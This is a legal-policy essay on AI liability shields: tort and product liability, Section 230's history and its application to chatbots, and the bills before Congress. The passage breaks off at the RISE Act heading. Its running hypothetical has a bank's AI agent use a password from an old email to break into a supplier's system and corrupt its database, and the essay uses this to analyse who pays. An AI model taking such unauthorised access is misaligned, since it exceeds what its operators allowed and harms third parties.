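# Should Congress Shield AI Companies from Liability?

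## What a liability shield is, and what AI companies face without one

A liability shield is a legal rule that stops or limits lawsuits or penalties against a company for harm it helped cause. The best-known American example is Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a shield specifically for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Its members disagree about whether to pass one or make those companies easier to sue.

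Some proposals would combine new duties for AI companies with limits on state law. A bipartisan pair of House members released a draft in June that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senate negotiators have worked on pairing a legal duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Other proposals would only add liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Democrats take control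 of both chambers in January and plan bills to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, but Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that any such bill faces steep odds while Donald Trump is president. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, has included developer liability in a published plan (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

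Until one side wins, an AI company faces roughly the law that a carmaker or an accounting firm faces.

### How an injured person sues today

Someone hurt by an AI system relies mainly on tort law, the mostly state-made law that lets injured people sue for money. Judges built much of it case by case, and the details vary from state to state. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report on health care, most suits over AI-related health injuries are heard in state courts under state law, with no uniform national framework.

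In a hypothetical case, a bank licenses an AI model from its developer and uses it to build an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to settle invoices. One of the bank's suppliers, a firm that prints payment cards, disputes a bill. The agent takes a password from an old email attachment, logs in to the supplier's system to change the billing record, and corrupts the database that runs the printing plant. The supplier spends $15 million on repairs and loses $35 million of business while the plant is idle, for a total of $50 million. Nobody at the bank or the developer told the agent to break in.

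The supplier's most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A plaintiff has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

Duty may be the hardest of these for the supplier to prove. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. Companies owe it broadly when they foreseeably risk injuring people or damaging property, but much more rarely when the only harm is lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a classic New York case, accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and an outside lender relied on it and lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo denied the lender recovery for negligence because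 it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Financial loss can be recoverable, however, when it follows from property damage. So the supplier would argue that the database was its property and that the idle weeks followed from the damage to it, and the developer would answer that scrambled data is not damaged property. If the agent had only tricked the supplier into paying a false invoice, the developer might owe nothing, however careless it had been. (The bank is more exposed here because it has a contract with the supplier.) Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem. The proposed cure is for judges to recognize a duty of care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

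Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The supplier might allege that the developer never tested whether its model would use passwords it came across, or that the bank gave the agent unrestricted access to its email archive. In medicine, law or finance, the profession often sets the standard of care, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *Built to Blame*. By contrast, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on how careful AI developers have to be. Defendants also hold much of the evidence. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff who can point to an egregious malfunction will usually find enough, but that the cost of doing so lowers the case's settlement value and may deter the suit altogether. Ramakrishnan would therefore let jurors infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone.

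To prove causation, the supplier has to show that the developer's particular lapse led to the damage, not just that the agent did it. For example, it might have to show that the missing test would have exposed the behavior and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI models are too opaque for plaintiffs to prove this reliably. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan's precedents come largely from litigation over drugs, asbestos and consumer goods. It is reasonable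 to expect judges to extend them to AI, but how far is uncertain.

The supplier can easily show damage in this case, because it has repair bills and lost orders. A court awards compensatory damages to make up a loss. It can add punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was worse than careless, and a developer may face them if its own records show that it knew of a risk.

### Product liability and strict liability

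Product liability, under which makers and sellers answer for defective products, offers a further route to the developer. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favors it for AI because a court can concentrate on the defect in the product and spend less effort on the developer's often opaque practices. Two kinds of claim matter most:

- On a claim of defective design, courts may weigh the product's risks against the cost of a safer alternative, or ask whether it performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The supplier could say that the model should have shipped with a block on using other people's passwords.
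- On a claim of failure to warn, the plaintiff argues that the maker left people ignorant of a risk that it knew or should have known about. The supplier could say that the model had gone around access limits in testing and that the developer never told the bank.

Ramakrishnan points out that product liability's risk-weighing and warning tests come close to ordinary negligence in practice, so a plaintiff may gain less than the common label "strict" suggests. Product liability also applies only to products, and state courts have not clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, Ramakrishnan writes, although some recent appellate rulings treat apps as products and a federal trial judge in Florida did the same for a chatbot. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants Congress to settle this by declaring AI systems to be products. Even then, product liability would cover only harm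 that comes through the sale or distribution of a product. A developer whose model does damage during internal use, or after thieves steal it from poorly guarded servers, would face only negligence claims.

Strict liability in the full sense applies even when the defendant took reasonable care. Courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. No established rule puts AI development in that class, though Weil and some other scholars think advanced AI belongs there. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has released a draft bill that would hold developers responsible despite reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties, such as the card printer, to sue developers.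 Under a strict rule, the printer would not have to show that the developer's testing and safeguards were inadequate, but it would still have to prove that the model caused its loss.

Some scholars would instead apply vicarious liability, the employment-law rule that makes an employer liable for torts its workers commit on the job. The AI agent would be treated like an employee of the bank, the developer or both. The analogy is weaker when an agent departs from its task. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds that person, which would ordinarily fall outside the scope of employment. The rule fits the break-in at the card printer better, because the agent broke in to do the job the bank had assigned.

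### Whom to sue, and how the bill divides

The supplier's realistic targets are the developer, which built the model, and the deployer, which is the business using it (here, the bank). Suing a user, such as the bank employee who set the agent its task, would add little, because an employer is normally liable for its staff's actions and has more money.

*Law Proofing the Future*, a March 2026 paper, relies on existing tort law for the basic tools to divide liability between these parties, with manufacturers answering for defects and users for negligent use. That division works tolerably for a self-driving car with a faulty sensor, but less well for an agent whose conduct came partly from the developer's training and partly from the bank's instructions and permissions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether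 a developer must guard against its models contributing to harm, or whether users share the blame for the instructions they give. California legislators have barred defendants in civil suits from using the AI's autonomy as a defense.

When jurors find more than one party at fault, state rules decide who pays what. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which must then recover the others' shares from them. The difference is large if one defendant is insolvent. LawAI recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI. Colorado chose relative fault in 2026 for a narrow class of cases. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that developers and deployers there divide responsibility by their degree of fault when automated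 decisions lead to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law.

The victim's own conduct counts too. If the card printer had carelessly shared its password by email, jurors might assign it part of the blame, and in many states a plaintiff who bears more than half recovers nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with such a cutoff were less likely to assign victims more than 50 percent of the blame than juries elsewhere. The cutoff may influence jurors, but other differences between states could also explain part of the gap.

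Private contracts also affect who pays. The bank's license may require it to cover the developer's legal costs and losses, which is called indemnification. The supplier never signed that license, so it could still sue the developer, but the bank would pay. LawAI suggests that Congress consider limiting how far powerful developers can shed responsibility this way.

### Damages for victims and penalties for governments

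The private damages discussed so far go to the injured party, and the court bases them on the loss. An attorney general or a federal agency can also seek penalties from a company that broke a statute. The legislature sets the size of the fine, the money normally goes to the public treasury, and officials often need not show that anyone was hurt. California and New York, for instance, now require developers of the most advanced models to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents. If the developer in the example had hidden the break-in from a state that requires such reports, officials could seek a fine, but it would not cover any of the card printer's $50 million loss.

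Injured people can sue under a statute only if it gives them a private right of action, either expressly or because a court reads one into it. California's law on companion chatbots expressly includes one. Where a statute has none, enforcement depends on how much time officials have and how willing they are to act.

Few federal penalties apply to AI. Ramakrishnan contrasts AI developers with makers of cars, chemicals and household goods, whose regulators can set safety standards, demand information or pursue recalls, and finds no comparable regime for AI development. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which prosecutors will struggle to show when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That warning is too bleak for the card printer, which has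 a plausible negligence suit, but it fits better where every company took reasonable care or the victim lost only money.

### Six forms of protection, applied to one $50 million loss

Shields differ in which of these claims they block. To compare them, suppose that the card printer proves its case, that jurors put 60 percent of the fault on the developer and 40 percent on the bank, and that each pays only its own share. Suppose also that jurors still count a shielded developer's fault, and that each shield protects developers but not deployers. The table shows how much of the $50 million each party would bear, in millions of dollars.

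| Form of protection | Developer | Bank | Card printer | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Immunity | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Safe harbor, conditions met | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Safe harbor, conditions not met | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption of state tort claims, with no federal claim instead | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Preemption of state AI statutes only | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of $10 million on the developer's damages | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
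| Government indemnity above $5 million | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Regulator's promise not to penalize | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Immunity defeats a claim regardless of the defendant's fault. The card printer can still sue the bank for negligence, but it has no claim against the developer, even if the developer knew about the defect and shipped the model anyway. AI companies' customers have reason to worry about this in states with joint and several liability, where the card printer could collect all $50 million from the bank and the bank would probably have no way to recover the developer's share.

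A safe harbor protects only companies that meet stated conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this approach the carrot, in contrast to the stick of ordinary tort suits. Developers get immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. If the conditions are a yearly audit and a published safety plan, a developer that did both is out of the case, and the card printer can sue only the bank. A developer that skipped the audit faces the full claim. Much of the litigation therefore concerns whether the developer complied, not whether it took reasonable care, so the safe harbor works only as well as its conditions reflect actual care. Legislators can also write a weaker version, in which meeting the conditions creates a presumption of reasonable care that the plaintiff may rebut.

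Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and its effect depends almost entirely on drafting. Because tort law is mostly state law, a federal statute that displaced state claims against developers without creating a federal claim would amount to immunity. Drafters can avoid that with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. If the clause preserves ordinary tort law, the card printer can still sue both companies for the whole $50 million, but a state attorney general can no longer seek fines under the AI-specific state statute, which is displaced. If the wording is vague, judges would have to decide whether a negligence verdict against a developer counts as state regulation of AI or as the same rule that applies to everybody.

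Under a cap on damages, the card printer can still sue both companies on every legal theory, but the developer pays only $10 million of its $30 million share. Some caps apply only to punitive damages or to pain and suffering. Neither kind would reduce the card printer's recovery, because its losses are all repair bills and lost business, but either would greatly reduce what the family of someone who died could recover.

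Government indemnity leaves the victim's rights intact and uses public money to cover part of the developer's liability. The card printer sues both companies and recovers everything. The developer pays the first $5 million of its share, and the Treasury reimburses the other $25 million. Of the forms that spare the developer money in this example, this is the only one that leaves the victim fully paid in every version, but taxpayers carry a risk that the developer created. Haykel's third approach, the net, is similar for the victim. A no-fault compensation scheme pays injured people without requiring them to prove that anybody was careless, though its designers have to choose whether the industry or the public funds it.

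A regulator that promises not to penalize a company gives up only the fines it could have imposed. An agency might promise not to fine any developer that reports an incident within three days. The card printer can still sue the developer and the bank for the full amount, because the agency cannot waive someone else's claim. A state attorney general can still enforce state law. The developer would probably tell jurors about its prompt report as a sign of good conduct, and they could give that whatever weight they liked.

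## Section 230: the protection social media companies got, and whether it covers AI

Of these forms of protection, Section 230 comes closest to immunity. An online service does not have to pass an audit or take reasonable care to get the statute's main protection, and it generally keeps that protection even after being warned that a post is harmful. Congress wrote the law in 1996 to solve a narrow problem raised by two libel suits, but both sides of the AI dispute now use its history to support their arguments.

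### Two libel suits and an amendment

In the early 1990s, companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy charged subscribers for access to message boards, news and games. Libel law treats people who spread a false statement differently depending on their role. A newspaper is a publisher, so it is liable for a libelous letter to the editor as though its own staff had written it. A bookstore is a distributor, so it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. Judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookstore.

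In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a publication sued CompuServe over what a rival gossip newsletter, uploaded by an outside contractor, had written about it. The federal judge compared CompuServe to a bookstore and ruled in its favor because it did not review the newsletter and had no reason to know what was in it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage firm sued Prodigy after an anonymous user of a Prodigy bulletin board accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service and used screening software and volunteer board leaders to remove offensive posts. A New York trial judge held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher.

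Under the two rulings, a service that deleted some offensive posts took on liability for every post it missed, while a service that deleted nothing was fairly safe. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in 1995 to reverse the Prodigy result. *Section 230* (2019), a one-page guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, identifies it as the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act. The House adopted the text as an amendment by 420 to 4, and it became part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

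Congress's stated aims in the statute include promoting the development of interactive computer services, keeping the market for them free of federal and state regulation, and removing disincentives to tools that help parents restrict what children see. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, connected those aims to the Prodigy problem, saying that Congress wanted "Good Samaritan" protection for services that moderated in good faith. None of the large social media companies existed yet. Facebook started in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006, so the firms Congress protected at the time were companies like CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online.

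### What the text protects

The central provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service "as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but not Meta, which owns Facebook.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, a short guide for Congress, explains that subsection (c)(2) protects "good faith" actions to restrict access to objectionable material, such as taking it down. A companion clause protects those who supply filtering tools. The protection for removals requires good faith, but the protection in (c)(1) does not.

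Whether (c)(1) applies usually depends on who supplied the information. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of that information. Because of the words "in part", a website and its user can both be providers of the same content, in which case the website loses the protection for that content.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. Since 2018 it has also allowed certain sex-trafficking claims. States may enforce their own laws only if those laws are consistent with it.

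In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that (c)(1) protects an online service even if it knows about a libel. The court could have read (c)(1) more narrowly and treated the service as a distributor, like a bookstore, which is liable once it knows. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received a flood of abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to America Online, more advertisements appeared, and he sued the company for taking too long to remove them. The court ruled that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so (c)(1) bars it too. It also feared that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever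 anybody complained about. Other courts followed, and in most cases knowing about a harmful post no longer made a service liable for it.

The main limit is the material contribution test, under which a service loses protection if it helped create what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with a 2008 Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a site for people seeking shared housing. The court held that Section 230 covered the site's open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, even if they wrote discriminatory things in it. Section 230 did not cover the site's search and email systems, because the company itself had designed them to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, another appeals court denied protection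 to a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them. The company had not written the records, but it had caused their unlawful disclosure. Google kept its protection in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, where its automated search snippet made it look as though a man had been involved in a child indecency case, because it had only removed spaces and changed fonts in other people's text.

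### How the protection has shrunk

Plaintiffs have increasingly avoided (c)(1) by suing over how a platform works rather than what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's own design. In August 2025 the same court revived part of a suit against X by two victims of child sexual exploitation (Berg, 2025, *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*). It held that Section 230 barred the claim that X knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, but not the claims that X was negligent and that its system for reporting abuse was defective. A Massachusetts court has also allowed claims that Instagram's design features injure children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does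 Not Immunize Meta*. Meta is citing Section 230 to challenge a Los Angeles verdict that held it and Google responsible for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta argues she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms.

Judges disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed claims over the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok recommended choking-challenge videos to her. It reasoned that an algorithmic feed may be the platform's own product. The Fourth Circuit barred a similar claim against Meta in 2025, and so did a New York appeals court, which warned of practically unlimited liability for other people's content. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that litigates such cases, expects the split to matter for AI in its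 *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), because a judge who sees a personalized feed as the company's own product will more readily see a chatbot the same way.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Meta on August 10, 2026 concerned the timing of appeals. Thousands of lawsuits by families, school districts and state attorneys general accuse Meta, TikTok and other companies of building products that addict or harm young users. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others continue. A defendant normally has to wait for the final judgment before appealing such a ruling. Meta relied on an exception for rights that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's right not to stand trial. The appeal therefore depended on whether Section 230 gives a company immunity from suit or only a defense to liability.

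Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, held that Section 230 is a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit. Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit in other laws, such as the PREP Act, which protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, but not in Section 230. Meta's best textual support was a sentence in subsection (e)(3) that bars both liability and any "cause of action" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read that sentence as ordinary preemption with some redundancy. She conceded that earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit," but the court had never had to decide the question. The Tenth Circuit had decided it the same way in 2016.

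Critics think the ruling removed the most valuable part of the law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that most suits over user content would eventually fail anyway, often under the First Amendment, so Section 230's benefit is ending them before they become expensive. In the Roommates.com case, Judge Alex Kozinski warned of websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Roommates.com lost its protection for some features and litigated for four more years before it won. The critics also dispute Nguyen's history. She noted that a congressional report described the changes to the House text, including the sentence Meta relied on, as "minor modifications". Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, answers that the negotiators added the sentence deliberately to make clear that the law preempts litigation.

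The critics' point about the added sentence is fair, but their point about the practical effect is weaker. A trial judge can still dismiss a suit under Section 230 at the outset, and Gonzalez Rogers did dismiss part of these claims. But a company that loses its motion to dismiss must now usually go through discovery and trial before an appeals court considers the question. A trial judge may allow an early appeal, though Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta's request for one. The ruling also leaves the scope of (c)(1) unchanged, so where the statute applies, a claim still fails no matter how careless the company was. If Congress wants an AI shield to spare developers the cost of litigation, it would be wise to write "immune from suit", as it did in the PREP Act.

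### Applying the test to a chatbot's answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local dentist, and it falsely answers that the dentist lost a license for insurance fraud. The dentist sues the developer for libel. To use (c)(1), the developer has to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another information content provider. It can show the first easily, because the definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server. It can show the second too, since libel is a claim about publishing. The dispute is over whether anyone else provided the statement about the dentist.

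The most natural view is that nobody else provided the text a chatbot writes. The model composed it, and the developer built and runs the model, so the developer is responsible at least "in part" for creating it. Cox took this view in 2023, in remarks quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). He said that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden, by then a senator, agreed and did not think the question was close. Their opinion does not bind judges, who interpret the words Congress enacted rather than two members' later recollections, but it makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to cover machine-written text.

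Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar argument in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. GZERO Media quotes him as saying that AI now generates poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Those verbs come from subsection (f)(4), which lists what a protected service's software may do, and Gorsuch's point was that writing something new is not on the list. His remark from the bench has no legal force, and the Court disposed of the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

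The first of two arguments for coverage is that a language model only rearranges what other people wrote. It learns from text written by third parties and produces the words that are statistically likely to come next. The Congressional Research Service compares this with autocomplete. Two federal trial courts have held that Section 230 protects search engines when their suggested search terms link a person's name with something embarrassing, because a suggestion indicates only that other users and websites have made the connection. On this view, the model is a neutral tool that works the same way whether its output is lawful or not.

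That argument doesn't fit the dentist's case. An autocomplete suggestion reflects what other people typed, but the chatbot made a factual claim that no one had made before. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, points out that human authors also rearrange words they have encountered, which does not excuse them from libel, as the Daily Journal notes in rejecting the "remix" defense. Volokh's stronger argument is that the dentist would have no one to sue if Section 230 protected a developer whose model invented an accusation. The law protects Facebook partly because the victim can still sue the person who wrote the post.

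The second argument for coverage is that the user's prompt produces the output. *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, gives the example of a user who orders a model to make up a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. That user has at least chosen whom to harm and how. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, thinks companies are normally at least partial creators of what their chatbots write, but she told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when they have reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. That seems right as policy, but it fits the statute awkwardly, because under (f)(3) two parties can both be responsible for the same content, so the user's part in the lie does not remove the developer's responsibility. Miers expects that generative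 AI will eventually need its own immunity.

Whether Section 230 applies will therefore depend largely on what the product did. A group of scholars whom the Congressional Research Service cites describes a spectrum from retrieval, which the law more likely covers, to creation, which it less likely covers. A chatbot that finds a newspaper article and quotes it word for word is close to a search engine. In the middle is a suit against Microsoft over a Bing summary that confused two men with similar names, one of whom had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The facts may each have come from somebody else's web page, but the software created the libel by combining them. Under the material contribution test, Microsoft would probably lose the protection.

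### What courts have done with AI output so far

The most direct ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, came in March 2026. Investors had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock, which scammers promoted through Facebook and Instagram ads. The investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used generative AI to write text and make images for those ads. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to apply Section 230. He reasoned that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

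On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of fraud, under Section 230. Those plaintiffs had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, which the scammers alone had written. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on the blog of Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman, argues that the two rulings suggest the statute has limited application to newly generated text. The post also reports that Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June, because a claim that Meta's own false statements led people to buy stock is in substance a securities claim, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law. The argument that Meta had made false statements itself got the plaintiffs past Section 230 but led to the dismissal of their suit, so Meta was not held liable even without the statute's protection.

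*Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on allegations the court had to assume were true, and other judges do not have to follow it. It also concerns a tool inside an advertising system, not a chatbot. A platform does not lose its protection just by using AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same trial court held that a site that used generative AI to moderate posts was still covered, according to Crowell & Moring.

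Chatbot makers have mostly relied on defenses other than Section 230. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had raised several defenses in a suit over a user's death, but not Section 230. A commentator interviewed there thought this suggested that some of these companies doubt it would work. In defamation suits, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025 on ordinary principles of fault and damages, and a Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents in July 2026 when allowing the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over Google's Bard chatbot to continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

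A Munich court has ruled under German law that false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were Google's own statements, as Glyn Moody recounts in Techdirt's *Liability stories*. The overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the court found that they made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google has said it will appeal. The ruling does not bind American judges, but a Section 230 defense in the United States would also be weaker if the AI made claims its sources did not.

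A developer would probably lose if it relied on Section 230 as a defense for something its model made up. This prediction is based on trial-court rulings and the statute's wording, and no federal appeals court had settled the question for chatbots when these cases were decided.

### Altman's testimony and the bill to exclude AI

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI and that the country needed a new one. When Senator Josh Hawley proposed letting people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they could already do so. Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that no federal law guaranteed victims the right to sue. OpenAI could still raise Section 230 as a defense in a lawsuit, because a witness's view of the law does not bind a court.

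A month later Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), described it as a clarification and gave deepfakes as an example of the harm. But the text went further and would have withdrawn protection whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The Congressional Research Service observed that this covered any online service that used a generative AI model, as well as the companies that offer them. A forum that used AI to translate or moderate its users' posts might have lost protection for a libel that a user wrote. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists opponents that are rarely allied,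 among them the American Civil Liberties Union, Americans for Prosperity and the industry group Chamber of Progress.

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, blocked it. According to the Congressional Record (2023), Cruz objected that the Commerce Committee had not debated the bill, taken testimony or voted on it. He also did not want to endanger the American lead over China in AI investment by "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on the industry. American AI startups had attracted more than $38 billion that year, over 14 times the Chinese figure. Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but wanted to use the threat of liability in a targeted way, particularly against platforms that censor their users. Hawley reminded Cruz that he had earlier favored letting people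 sue technology companies under the usual rules, and asked why AI was different. Cruz answered that AI was too important an area of innovation to treat that way.

LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill as dead, with its referral to the Commerce Committee as the last action. Congress has not enacted an exclusion since, and the statute had no exception for AI when the Ninth Circuit reviewed its exceptions in August 2026. Hawley has continued to call for the repeal of Section 230, but he has also moved to creating liability directly, as in his bill with Murphy on hacking by AI agents. This makes sense if Altman and Cox are right, because removing a defense that probably does not apply would change little for chatbot makers, and an injured person would still need a claim to bring.

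### The lesson each side draws

Hawley sees Section 230 as a subsidy that went wrong. In *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), a statement from his office, he accused the companies of using their "subsidy from government" to censor people, and on the Senate floor he argued that parents could not sue them for harm to their children as they could sue a drugmaker. On this account, Congress protected an industry before anyone knew what it would become, and by the time the harms were visible, the companies were too powerful for Congress to act. By the same reasoning, AI companies should never get such protection.

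Supporters of Section 230 see the same history as a success. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Bill Threatens National Security*, Digital Liberty, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, credits the shield with letting people build online businesses without permission, creating great wealth and allowing new media outlets to grow outside the control of the old gatekeepers. Reason makes a related argument that legal risk would lead AI companies, especially smaller ones, to drop useful products.

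Hawley's side has the stronger argument about permanence. Congress meant to help young services and encourage moderation, but the protection is still in place decades after the industry matured, and the largest companies now rely on it. Congress has cut it back significantly only once in thirty years, for sex trafficking. Judges did most of the narrowing, case by case, after injuries had already happened. An AI shield without an expiry date could well outlast its purpose too.

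It is hard to show that Section 230 caused the harms of social media. Much of what critics object to is lawful speech, and the First Amendment would protect many platforms even if Congress repealed the statute. The growth of American internet companies also doesn't show that AI needs the same help. Cruz's own figure counts against that argument, because investors put the $38 billion into AI startups in a year when Altman was telling senators that Section 230 was the wrong framework and Cox was saying that it would not protect ChatGPT. Investors may have expected lenient courts or later action by Congress, but they invested before Congress had given AI companies a shield.

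The analogy is weakest on who else can pay. Section 230 makes the person who wrote the post liable instead of the service. A shield for AI developers would often leave no one liable, or only a business customer that had no hand in designing the model. A platform also receives far more posts than its staff could read before publication, whereas a developer trains its own model and can test it before release, even if it cannot predict every answer. Section 230 also deals with publishing, and the supplier whose database an AI agent corrupted is not complaining about anything published. Its claim would probably survive (c)(1) even if the statute covered every word a chatbot writes.

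AI developers can claim to be in Prodigy's position in one respect. A company that tests its models for dangerous behavior creates records showing that it knew about the danger, and a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for them. A rule that punished careful testing would be as perverse as the one Congress reversed in 1996. But AI developers have less incentive to avoid testing than online services had to avoid moderating, because negligence law also penalizes a developer that fails to test, while CompuServe was safe as long as it did not review what users posted. If Congress wanted to borrow from Section 230 for this problem, the good-faith protection for moderation in (c)(2) would be a closer model than the unconditional protection in (c)(1). Congress could perhaps adapt it to limit how plaintiffs may use a developer's safety tests.

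## The bills in Congress that would limit AI companies' liability

None of the main proposals in Congress would protect AI developers as broadly as Section 230(c)(1) protects online platforms. The closest is a Senate bill that offers developers a safe harbor when licensed professionals use their products. The other proposals would preempt state law, and how many lawsuits they would block depends mostly on a few words in their savings clauses. Pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, but sponsors can reintroduce them, and later drafts will probably reuse their language.

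### The RISE Act

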